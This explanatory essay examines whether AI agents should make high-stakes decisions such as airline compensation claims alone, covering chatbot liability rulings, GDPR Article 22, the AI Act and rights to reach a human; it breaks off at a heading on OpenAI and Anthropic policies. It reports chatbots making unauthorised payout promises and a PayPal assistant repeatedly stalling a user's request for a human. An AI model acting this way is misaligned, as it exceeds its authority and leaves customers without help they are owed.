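# When AI systems should not make high-stakes decisions alone, and why low-variance decisions are an exception

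## Which decisions are meant, and the argument against automating them

Automated decision-making means using software to decide matters such as whether a particular person gets a loan, a benefit, a job interview or a refund. Some of this software uses no AI and only follows rules a programmer wrote. An AI agent, which is a program built around a large language model, can handle messier cases. It reads a customer's message in ordinary words, looks up records in other systems, applies a written policy and then acts, for instance by paying out money. Whether an organisation should let such an agent decide alone depends largely on what happens when the agent is wrong.

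In customer service, companies can already give agents this power. The translation company DeepL says its agent handles a refund request by extracting the details from the message, logging into the account system through a browser as an employee would, and comparing the customer's subscription and billing dates with the company's policy documents. The agent then starts the cancellation and calculates the refund. Companies can choose whether the agent needs a person's approval before this last step. The software company Salesforce also offers agents that process refunds with no person involved, within the permissions set by the company using them.

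*Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a more recent product, a feature called Resolutions that Amazon Web Services announced on November 30, 2026. When a customer has received the wrong item, the AI agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. It brings in a person only if the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case calls for human judgement. Previously, Wheatley writes, the agent had to call on a person for a return or an insurance claim, which often left the customer on hold. These accounts come from suppliers, so they show what companies can now let agents do, but they are poor evidence of how often the agents are right.

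### An airline with 100,000 claims

A hypothetical airline receives 100,000 compensation claims a year, averaging €300 each, and is considering whether to let an AI agent decide them. The claims total €30 million a year. The airline is subject to the actual rules of the European Union.

EU law gives a passenger a fixed sum after a delay of more than three hours, a cancellation at less than 14 days' notice, or a refusal to let the passenger board. The reform that the European Parliament adopted in July 2026 leaves the amounts unchanged. Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026), an official summary of the reform, lists them as €250 for journeys of up to 1,500 km, €400 for longer journeys within the EU and other journeys of up to 3,500 km, and €600 for all other journeys. In the €600 band, an airline may pay half if it offers re-routing or if the passenger arrives no more than four hours late.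 If 80% of the airline's claims fall in the lowest band and 10% in each of the others, the average is €300.

The steps so far are arithmetic, but the exemption for "extraordinary circumstances" is harder to apply. The airline owes nothing if such an event caused the disruption. The event must be beyond the airline's control and directly linked to the flight, and the airline must have taken all reasonable measures to avoid the disruption. The reform's list of such events includes war, bad weather, unruly passengers and strikes by airport staff, but it is open-ended. Before the reform, Lufthansa Group complained in *Protecting consumers* that the assessment often depends on the individual case, and it counted more than 200 cases about the regulation before the European Court of Justice. The new rules apply from mid-2027, according to *Air passenger rights reform* (Heinz, 2026). They give the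 airline thirty days to pay a claim or justify its refusal, and it must name the exact circumstance it relies on.

Real airlines are close to the invented one. Lufthansa Group has built a tool for these claims, which Lufthansa and SWISS have used, and aims to automate the process from end to end with minimal staff involvement. Wirths and Noack describe the pressure behind such plans in *Customer Service Transformation at the Lufthansa Group*. In summer 2022, after mass cancellations had increased both complaints and compensation cases, the group's airlines received about 220,000 pieces of customer feedback in three months. Wirths and Noack write that the group's software already checks many compensation cases fully automatically, but they do not specify whether it also refuses claims. Airlines can also buy a system. IGT Solutions says its *IGT EU261Xpress.AI* uses generative AI to validate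 a passenger's documents and calculate compensation within seconds.

### Advising, deciding and carrying out

The argument against automation is about deciding, as distinct from advising or carrying out a decision. Suppose a passenger claims compensation for a short flight that landed four hours late. An AI agent advises if it reads the file and proposes a payment of €250, but leaves the choice to a claims handler. It decides if its answer becomes the airline's answer. It carries out a decision if the handler has already approved the claim and the agent only transfers the money and sends the letter. If the agent pays €520 when the handler approved €250, anyone can find the mistake by comparing the payment with the approval. If the agent wrongly decides that the passenger is owed nothing, there is no approval to compare its decision with, so someone has to work through the claim again to find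 the mistake.

Suppliers sell these roles side by side. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes an agent that looks up a customer's order history, works out the refund and starts the return while guiding a human representative through the conversation. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), which AWS published the same day, announces support for a standard way of connecting models to other software and gives the example of an agent that processes refunds with no human involved. In PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* (2026), Ben Griefer, president of the payments company Maverick Payments, argues that an agent that flags a suspicious transaction for review adds speed without adding risk, whereas one that declines a legitimate customer has made a business decision on the company's behalf.

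Advice can turn into a decision without anyone intending it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards a process as equivalent to an automated one if people accept a system's output mainly because the system produced it. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to assess the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a similar test in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It counts a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, so a decision is still solely automated if a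 claims handler simply clicks "approve" on everything.

### Review, monitoring and audit

Human review here means that a person who is able and authorised to change the outcome examines the individual case before the outcome takes effect. At ten minutes a claim, reviewing every claim would take the airline nearly 17,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs.

Monitoring takes less staff time than reviewing every claim. A supervisor watches the agent's decisions as they come through and can halt the agent or pull out a case that looks wrong, but most claims go through without anyone reading them. This fits the EDPS's broad definition of human oversight, in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. An audit comes later still. Staff might re-examine 500 of last month's refusals to estimate the error rate, the share of decisions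 that are wrong. The results can improve next month's decisions, and the airline can reopen the wrong refusals it finds, but the audit doesn't help a passenger outside the sample who has already given up.

An unsupervised decision is one by an AI system that takes effect before any person has reviewed that case. By this definition, an airline with attentive monitoring and a careful monthly audit still makes tens of thousands of unsupervised decisions.

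Most deployments mix the two through escalation, where the AI system passes a case to a person because it is uncertain or unusual, or because a mistake would be serious. CX Dive reports that in Amazon's product, either the customer or the agent can start the handover. The protection escalation gives depends on what triggers it. A refund limit like the one in Resolutions protects the company against large overpayments but doesn't guard against wrongful refusals, because a refusal pays out nothing and so never reaches the limit.

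How much oversight a system needs depends on how much it could harm people. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight when the risk to individuals is high and accepts lighter approaches when it is low.

### High stakes and legal exposure

A decision is high-stakes if it can seriously affect someone's money, health, rights, work, home or access to services. It is legally exposed if a wrong decision would give the affected person or a regulator a claim against whoever made it. Often a decision is both, as when a public authority wrongly stops a disability benefit, but it can be one without the other.

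Suppose a charity runs a small hardship fund and turns down a tenant, who then loses the flat. The stakes for the tenant are very high, but nobody had a right to the grant, so the tenant would ordinarily have no claim against the charity. Or suppose the airline wrongly refuses €250 to a well-paid consultant. The consultant barely notices the loss, but EU law entitles them to the money and they can pursue the airline for it.

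Data protection law treats the two ideas as closely related. The ICO's guidance applies to any decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect" on a person. Separating them is useful because the harm falls on the person concerned, while the legal exposure falls on the deployer. The deployer is the company or public body that uses the AI system to decide, as distinct from the developer that built it. A deployer that considered only its own exposure would see little reason not to hand the hardship fund to an agent.

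The airline's claims are all legally exposed, but only some are high-stakes. Losing €300 irritates many passengers, but it is serious for one who borrowed money for a hotel room. The airline usually cannot tell from the claim form which passenger it is dealing with.

### The argument

The case for keeping a person in charge of such decisions has five premises:

1. The system makes errors and cannot reliably tell which cases it has got wrong.
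2. Some of these errors do serious harm that is hard to undo.
3. The deployer answers for each error.
4. A good average does not excuse a single wrong decision.
5. Human review would prevent enough errors to be worth its cost.

The conclusion is that a person should decide, unless one of the premises fails for the kind of decision in question.

The argument depends on the words after "and" in premise 1, because an agent that got 3% of claims wrong but knew which 3% could escalate those and safely decide the rest. The EDPS warns against relying on a system to know when it is wrong. It says automated systems are often poorly equipped to assess their own limits, and a system that registers high uncertainty may still carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand over the case. It has in mind cases such as a welfare system finding income records that conflict with the income a claimant declared.

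Premise 2 is about severity, meaning how much harm or cost a single wrong decision causes, and whether anyone can put it right afterwards. Paying a wrongly refused €250 late, with interest, more or less repairs the error, but a late payment does not give the tenant back the flat.

Premise 3 is a claim about the law, so rulings against companies over what their chatbots told customers are directly relevant to it. Premise 4 responds to the objection that the agent may make fewer mistakes than people. If the agent decided 99% of the airline's 100,000 claims a year correctly and staff only 97%, using the agent would cut wrong decisions from 3,000 a year to 1,000. According to premise 4, the airline still could not answer any of those 1,000 passengers by pointing to the 99,000 correct decisions.

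Without premise 5, the argument would show only that the decisions are dangerous, which is no reason to give them to people who might do worse. The conclusion does not follow if reviewers miss the agent's errors, or if the burden of catching them outweighs the harm they would do.

Griefer reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He argues that a person should approve the final ruling on a disputed high-value chargeback (the reversal of a card payment) because the cost of being wrong across thousands of transactions is too high. A low enough error rate could in principle resolve this concern, since it is about the total cost. Premise 4 is more demanding because it concerns what the company owes to an individual customer.

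Some of the premises will go out of date faster than others. Researchers can measure how often agents err and how many of those errors a reviewer catches, and a better model could change the results within months. Legislatures and courts decide who is responsible for the errors, and they act more slowly. So the argument could be sound for a given decision today and fail for the same decision later, even if the law hasn't changed.

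The argument can also fail today for some decisions and hold for others. Premises 1 and 2 are weaker for low-variance decisions, which are, roughly, those where a few recorded facts settle the answer and a mistake can do only limited harm. Some of the airline's claims are close to this. If a flight landed four hours late because the airline had no crew ready, the flight records show the distance and the arrival time, and the payment is at most €600. If the airline instead blames a thunderstorm, but other carriers took off in the same hour, the possible payment is the same, but the records don't settle whether the airline owes it.

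## Who is liable when an AI system decides wrongly

Suppose the airline's agent wrongly accepts the thunderstorm as an excuse and refuses a passenger the €250 the airline owes. The airline still owes the money, whether a clerk or a language model refused the claim. The passenger's right comes from EU law, and a court would examine why the flight was late. So where the law already entitles someone to a sum, premise 3 (the deployer answers for each error) needs little defense.

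The premise is less obvious when an AI system gives a customer false information or promises something the company never meant to give. The customer then has no existing right to rely on and must argue that the system's words count as the company's. The best-known rulings involve such cases, so they apply only indirectly to an agent that decides claims.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page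 where the airline said it did not accept requests after travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket out for C$794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket home for C$845.38, then applied for the reduction on November 17. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The duty followed from the relationship between a company and its customer, and the airline's web page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the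 chatbot accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was right, and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Air Canada mainly argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its human staff told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

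Moffatt had learned by telephone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way. With taxes and charges, the two flights should have cost C$979.48. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

This case is a weak basis for a general rule. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had trained or tested the chatbot, which might have shown that the wrong answer was not negligent. The airline also did not appear to rely on a disclaimer, and the chatbot reportedly wasn't built with AI. But the principle is older than chatbots. Sookman cites a US appeals court that in 1972 held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal its computer had made, reasoning that a computer works only from the information and directions people give it. A company using a language model might reply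 that nobody gave its system any such direction, and a German company has since tried that argument.

### The German rulings

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, sells beauty treatments. In April 2025, a user asked its website's chatbot about the two managing directors, doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and offered an appointment. Neither held that qualification, and in two further answers the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW demanded a binding promise not to repeat the claims, and €260 in costs. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, had it reprogrammed and admitted the error, but it refused to sign or pay, so the association sued.

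Aesthetify offered a much fuller defense than Air Canada had. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decided what any single answer would say. It also said that it could not have foreseen the error, because an outside contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own web texts, which contained no false claims about the two men. Finally, it argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes.

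On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. The judges reasoned that Aesthetify controlled the limits within which the chatbot worked, and had proved it by easily stopping the false answers afterwards with an added instruction and a keyword filter. They compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a user's entries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated the output of such software as the conduct of the company behind it, although no person takes part in each contract. The Hamm court reached the same result even though nobody can trace how a language model reaches an answer. According to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the chatbot's answers count as the company's own conduct.

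The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if it had owed only a duty of reasonable care. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications, a false answer was foreseeable, and preventing it before launch would have been easy. The company was also liable for its contractor's carelessness. The judges doubted that consumers would be cautious about the chatbot's answers. They thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to disbelieve.

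The order binds the company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case as one in which the doctors were liable. Each culpable repetition can cost the company up to €250,000. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is also liable for errors that a user provokes with leading questions. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June.

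Two weeks later LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates alongside its search results. A search for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" had produced an overview linking the publisher to subscription traps and fraud. Google's system had mixed in information about other businesses, though none of the linked pages connected the publisher to those businesses. The court therefore treated the overview as a new statement by Google and granted an interim injunction on May 28. To get the injunction, the publisher did not have to show that Google was at fault or that anyone had stopped buying its books.

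Google argued that users know they must check the links. The judges replied that speakers are responsible for their false statements even if readers could disprove them, and that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check its output. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. Previously, search engines had to act only after someone alerted them to an obvious violation. Google will challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026).

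German courts disagree about whether search engine operators are liable for AI-generated answers. On June 1, a Berlin court refused to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as digests of other people's websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). A court in Aachen later issued an injunction against Google after its AI Mode falsely attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor and Google declined to act on the doctor's complaint. The injunction barred the false answers (Pfitzer, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, 2026).

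The Berlin ruling would be little help to an airline whose agent tells a passenger that a claim has failed. The agent is stating the airline's position on the airline's own debt, not summarising someone else's website, so the passenger could not attribute the statement to a third party.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court found a company not liable for false information from its general-purpose AI app. In June 2025, a man asked the app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app repeated the claim and generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the information was wrong. After he provided the university's own admissions information, the app's output acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. *Chinese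 AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons and published by CTILS, dates the ruling to December 2025.

浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, gives the court's four reasons for not enforcing the promise:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as a company's agent, representative or messenger.
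- The company had not used the model to set or communicate any intention to pay.
- Neither general social attitudes nor business custom gave the man good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever declared itself bound by what the app generated.

The remaining question was whether the company was liable for the false information itself. The court treated the app as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply and the man had to prove fault. The court found no fault because the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and had used standard methods to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before answering. The man also offered no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or suffered any other loss, and the court found that the false answer had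 not affected his choice.

The Hangzhou result looks opposite to Moffatt's, but the test was similar, since both claimants had to prove fault, reliance and loss. Moffatt had bought two tickets before anyone at the airline corrected the chatbot, whereas the man in Hangzhou had spotted the error before the app promised him anything. The German claimants had an easier task because they wanted a court to stop false statements, which did not require proof of financial loss.

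Who deployed the system matters even more, in my reading of the rulings' logic, than these differences in proof.

The Hangzhou company ran a general-purpose question-answering app, and its business had nothing to do with the university's campuses. Air Canada and Aesthetify put chatbots on their own websites to answer questions about their fares and doctors, and they could have checked the likely answers in advance. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from the Hangzhou case and other Chinese rulings that courts there expect more of a provider that has more control over the service and earns more from it.

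An airline that sets up an agent to decide claims and send out the results is using it to communicate the airline's intentions, so the court's second reason would not obviously protect the airline. One of the court's judges warned the public in 浙江法治报 to use such apps to help with writing and looking things up, but never to let the apps decide for them. The airline has chosen to let its agent decide claims, which is the kind of use the judge warned against.

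### When a promise binds the company

KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes a dispute much closer to a compensation claim. Robert Brown, of Draper, Utah, had a home warranty and a failing air conditioner. He turned down an offer that would have left him paying $1,800 and used the warranty company's online chat to ask for the maximum payout of $3,000. He received a reply accepting his request, then later messages that payment was under way. When no money came, he called the company. An employee told him that it had been using an AI chatbot for about a week and that the chatbot was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay, then agreed to after KSL contacted it.

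No court ruled on Brown's case, but a doctrine called apparent authority fits it well. An agent has actual authority to do what the company permits, and apparent authority to do what the company's behaviour leads a reasonable customer to think it permits. If a shop puts someone behind the returns desk, a customer can assume this person may approve a return, even if the manager has privately forbidden it. The warranty company had put its chatbot where customers settle claims, so Brown could reasonably assume the chatbot was allowed to settle one.

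In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that US courts should apply the doctrine to chatbots, because the company chooses and controls the system while customers cannot check what it is allowed to promise. She responds to the objection that this would discourage companies from trying new technology by arguing that it would encourage them to build more accurate systems and keep meaningful human review. Her answer is persuasive for promises of this size, but it concerns what courts should do, and DLA Piper found no US ruling comparable to Moffatt or Hamm as of June 2026. The doctrine also assumes an agent, and the Hangzhou court denied that software can be one. A US court could avoid this problem by treating the chatbot's words as the company's own, as in the State Farm case.

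The company's best defense would be unilateral mistake. In many legal systems, a party can escape a contract if it was mistaken about something important and the other side knew or should have known. For example, a customer who sees a $3,000 laptop on sale for $3 usually can't insist on that price. Brown should have suspected an error if the chatbot had offered him $300,000, but he had asked for what he understood to be the maximum under his plan, and nothing about the acceptance looked odd. A customer who talks a chatbot into an 80% discount is in a weaker position than Brown. It is also unclear whose mistake it would be, because nobody at the company held any belief about Brown's claim when the chatbot accepted it. The company would have to rely on its mistaken belief about how the chatbot would behave.

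Mistakes that look plausible are therefore the hardest to undo. If the airline's agent approves €400 for a passenger who was due €250, the passenger has little reason to doubt the amount.

### Passing the cost to the developer

A deployer that has to pay may want to recover the money from whoever built the system. That separate dispute does not delay the customer's claim, since Aesthetify was responsible for its contractor whatever the two had agreed. How much the deployer can recover depends mostly on the contract, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability. There may also be little to recover. If the agent wrongly refuses €250, the airline already owed that sum, so it loses only the interest, legal costs and staff time.

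Whether deployers or developers should bear the cost is partly an economic question. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model it mathematically and find that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best arrangement may change as the technology develops. Their result is theoretical, but it is a reason to ask whether liability changes what deployers do.

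California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to DLA Piper, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The law would therefore rule out Aesthetify's argument about autonomy, but not its argument that nobody could have foreseen the error. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

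The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But it compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files, not for financial loss alone. A passenger wrongly refused €250 therefore cannot use it against the developer, and neither can the airline. Someone who became ill after a defective system stopped their benefits might have a claim if they could prove that the defect caused the illness.

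Insurance is another way to shift the cost, but general liability policies may now exclude generative AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for it since January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage anyway, so a wrongly handled refund is more likely to fall under professional liability insurance, where coverage depends on the individual policy. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched one with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A deployer might struggle to claim on such a policy if its agent's error rate has not changed since launch.

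### Whether the sums are too small to matter

C$650.88 is a trivial sum for an airline, as €260 is a small one for a clinic. A company could reasonably decide that paying such awards is cheaper than paying people to read every claim.

Suppose the airline's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 valid claims a year, averaging €300, and that each passenger who fights the refusal costs the airline €500 in legal expenses on top of the compensation. If all 1,000 fight, the airline pays €800,000 instead of the €300,000 it owed. If only 50 do, it pays €40,000, which is €260,000 less than it owed, and the other 950 passengers lose the €285,000 they were owed. The refusals cost the airline more than paying the claims would only if more than 375 passengers fight. Wrongful refusals can therefore be profitable when few people challenge them. In that situation, liability gives the airline no reason to monitor its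 agent, and De Chiara and colleagues' condition for making operators liable is not met.

Companies face more than individual claims. A consumer association brought the Hamm case, and it did not need to find an injured patient. After an injunction like that one, a single culpable repetition could lead to a fine as large as 833 average claims at the airline. Courts rarely impose the maximum, and the order covers only the conduct the court prohibited, but a company that keeps running an uncorrected system after such an order takes a serious risk. EU countries must also let approved consumer bodies seek compensation for whole groups, and US law allows class actions. Group actions suit errors by an AI agent unusually well, because one faulty instruction can produce hundreds of nearly identical refusals, which are easier to argue together than hundreds of separate misjudgements by staff. Data protection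 authorities can also fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching people's rights over automated decisions.

These larger costs are uncertain and slow to arrive because they depend on somebody noticing a pattern across many refusals. No single passenger can see that pattern, since each gets one refusal with a plausible explanation. Brown knew what the chatbot had promised him and could show the messages to a reporter, but a passenger whose claim is refused because of a thunderstorm may never find out that other airlines' flights took off.

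## Laws and usage policies that require a person to decide

Some laws, and some of the terms that AI companies impose on businesses using their models, forbid AI systems from making certain decisions unsupervised or allow it only under certain conditions. These rules apply even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. They also apply before anything has gone wrong, whereas courts can hold a company liable only after someone has noticed an error and complained.

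### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a solely automated decision that has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects to the decision.

A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. Germany, for example, authorises fully automated administrative decisions only where a law permits them and the authority has no discretion. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

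This intervention can come after the decision. If an exception applied, the airline's agent could refuse a claim without human review, provided the passenger could later get an employee to reconsider it. That protects passengers who ask, but not those who believe the explanation about the thunderstorm and give up.

Probably none of the exceptions applies to the airline. No law specifically authorises airlines to automate refusals. Consent must be freely given, so the airline would need to offer another route to passengers who don't want an agent to decide. Data protection authorities also interpret "necessary" strictly. Under their joint guidelines, automation may be necessary for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically sift them by hand. The airline receives more claims than that, but about ten full-time employees could review them all,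 which should be feasible for a company paying out €30 million a year.

### When a score counts as the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it disclosed its method only in outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

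The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

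Suppose the airline buys software that rates from 0 to 100 how likely extraordinary circumstances are to have caused a delay, and its clerks refuse every claim rated above 80. By the court's reasoning, the rating is the decision, and the software's supplier may be the one making it. The airline would have a much better case if the clerks checked the weather records themselves and overruled the rating in a third of the claims. The court did not specify how heavily someone must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision, so many cases between these two are unclear.

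### Whether refusing €250 is significant enough

Article 22 applies to the airline's refusals only if they have a legal or similarly significant effect. The authorities' guidelines give the denial of a housing or child benefit as an example of a legal effect. Refusing compensation that EU law grants looks similar, except that the passenger still has the same right to €250 afterwards, whereas a public authority's refusal of a benefit generally stands until someone overturns it.

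It is easier to argue that some refusals have a similarly significant effect. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. The authorities consider how much a decision changes someone's circumstances or choices and how long the effect lasts. By that standard, losing €250 is not significant for the well-paid consultant, but it may be for a passenger who borrowed money for a hotel. One refusal can also affect several people, and could cost a family of four on a long-haul flight €2,400.

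Courts have applied the rules on automated decisions to fairly small amounts. In 2021 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to deductions that the ride-hailing company Ola had automatically made from a driver's earnings. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. It held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data. Neither case settles whether the rules cover an airline's automated decisions on delay compensation. Drivers live on their earnings, whereas delay compensation is a one-off payment, and the Austrian case was about what the company had to explain, not whether losing a phone contract was significant.

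The airline would have to collect more personal data to find out which passengers badly need the money, so it would be safer to assume that Article 22 covers its refusals.

### Changes in the EU and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also have made clear that automating a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision instead.

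The first part met resistance. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the member states that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, keeps the wording about a right, but it also restores the second part, or never fully removed it. A recital, which guides courts in interpreting a law, adds that a company may automate a decision even if a person could also make it. This would weaken the main objection to the airline's use of the contract exception, though the airline would still have to show a connection with its contract and offer human intervention on request.

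On October 21, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations can start once the European Parliament settles its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a new law.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer have to qualify for one of three exceptions to make most automated decisions with significant effects. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. The airline could therefore let an agent refuse ordinary claims, but it would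 need to be more careful with a passenger who writes that the delay made her miss a hospital appointment.

EU law prohibits fully automated high-stakes decisions by default and British law mostly permits them, but under both, a person often has to review a case only if the customer asks.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

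Monitoring alone could satisfy this duty, so a person does not generally have to supervise each decision. The legislators made an exception for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For these, the Act normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The first major revision of the Act has delayed some of its requirements, according to *EU AI Act implementation* from the research project ALFIE. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and public benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates.

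Annex III does not list airline compensation. Its entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so even an insurer's refusal of a claim would fall outside it. The Act's oversight duty is therefore unlikely to apply to the airline, whenever that duty takes effect.

### A right to reach a person

In July 2026, hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125. PayPal's automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer.

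*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) uses Pollick's case to criticise laws that guarantee a person's involvement only in "significant" or "consequential" decisions. If an algorithm had denied her knee surgery, a growing number of US states would have required a licensed professional to approve the denial. Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets people who receive an unfavourable consequential decision request review by a trained person who can overturn it, but Pollick's loss would not qualify.

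Starting in 2027, new privacy rules in California will let consumers opt out of having significant decisions about them automated. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. Elliott objects that this makes human review a loophole for companies instead of a right for customers. That seems a little harsh, since an appeal may help a wrongly refused customer more than an opt-out they didn't know they needed.

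AB 1609, another Californian law, comes closer to what Pollick needed. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in revenue. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that they must put a customer through to an employee within 15 minutes or schedule a return call, and that each violation can cost them up to $5,000. To adapt, Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handover into their AI products, and Zendesk has stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes.

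In October 2025, the Dutch consumer authority ACM and data protection authority AP set out similar expectations. They said companies must let customers speak to an employee, make it clear when customers are dealing with a chatbot, and prevent the chatbot from giving incorrect, evasive or misleading answers. They also called for clearer European rules.

A passenger who reaches an employee still has to persuade them that the refusal was wrong, and the employee needs the authority to reopen the claim. These rules make it easier to complain about unsupervised decisions but don't prevent them.

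### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

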